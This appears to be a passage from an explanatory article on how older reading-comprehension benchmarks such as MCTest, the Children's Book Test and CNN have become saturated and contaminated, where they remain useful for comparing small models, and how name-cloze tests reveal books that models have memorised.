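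A check for today's models therefore has to distinguish lucky guesses from remembered answers. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had six leading models answer a set of questions about documents without seeing the documents, even if they were unsure. Guessing on the questions with two possible answers would have given them about 3% of the answers. They got more than half of those questions right, which suggests that they already knew some of the answers.

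### What can the old tests still do?

MCTest can no longer distinguish between leading models, because the best systems of 2019 had already almost matched its human raters. The name and common-noun questions in the Children's Book Test are nearly as limited, since GPT-2 got about nine in ten right and some of the remaining answers depend on an author's unpredictable choice of word. On CNN, RoBERTa reached 86.8% in 2021, but nobody knows the highest achievable score. Researchers now seldom run leading models on any of these datasets, so the evidence for saturation comes mainly from smaller and older models, but it is still strong because those models left so little room for improvement.

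*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the useful information in a saturated and contaminated test comes from the few questions that are still difficult and unseen by models. In these datasets, even those questions are unreliable. Many of the hardest CNN questions are ambiguous, and some of the hardest MCTest questions are probably faulty, such as one about a purple fence that isn't in the story. A model that gets them right may just have memorized the answers.

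The tests are more useful for comparing small models trained on the same text. *MoEUT* (2024) compares ways of building a language model that uses the same layers repeatedly instead of having a separate set for each step. Four designs with 44 million parameters, fewer than half as many as the smallest GPT-2, had these scores on the Children's Book Test:

| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard, with separate layers | 81.3% |
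| MoEUT, with shared layers | 81.1% |
| Earlier design with shared layers (SUT) | 51.1% |
| SUT with one component removed | 66.3% |

All four learned from C4, a large collection of web pages, so no design had an advantage from seeing different books. The 30-point gap between MoEUT and SUT therefore probably reflects how well they learned. Comparing models of different sizes would be less fair, because larger ones tend to memorise more of their training text. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) also tests small language models on the Children's Book Test.

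MCTest can serve a similar purpose, but its small size is still a problem. Khashabi and colleagues trained a small model on RACE, the collection of English exams, and it scored 62.5% on 320 MCTest questions. Adding training questions from SQuAD raised the score to 69.4%. The team had tried several additional datasets and reported the one that helped most, so the gain may be partly luck.

Old books are also useful for finding out what a model remembers. On Chang and colleagues' name-cloze test, BERT scored almost zero for every book except *Fifty Shades of Grey*, where it got 13%. They then found the novel in BookCorpus, part of BERT's training data, although the collection's creators had described its contents as free books by unpublished authors. A researcher could use the Children's Book Test in the same way by removing the story and the list of candidates. A model that filled in "Baxter"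 in the sentence about exaggeration would almost certainly be remembering the book.
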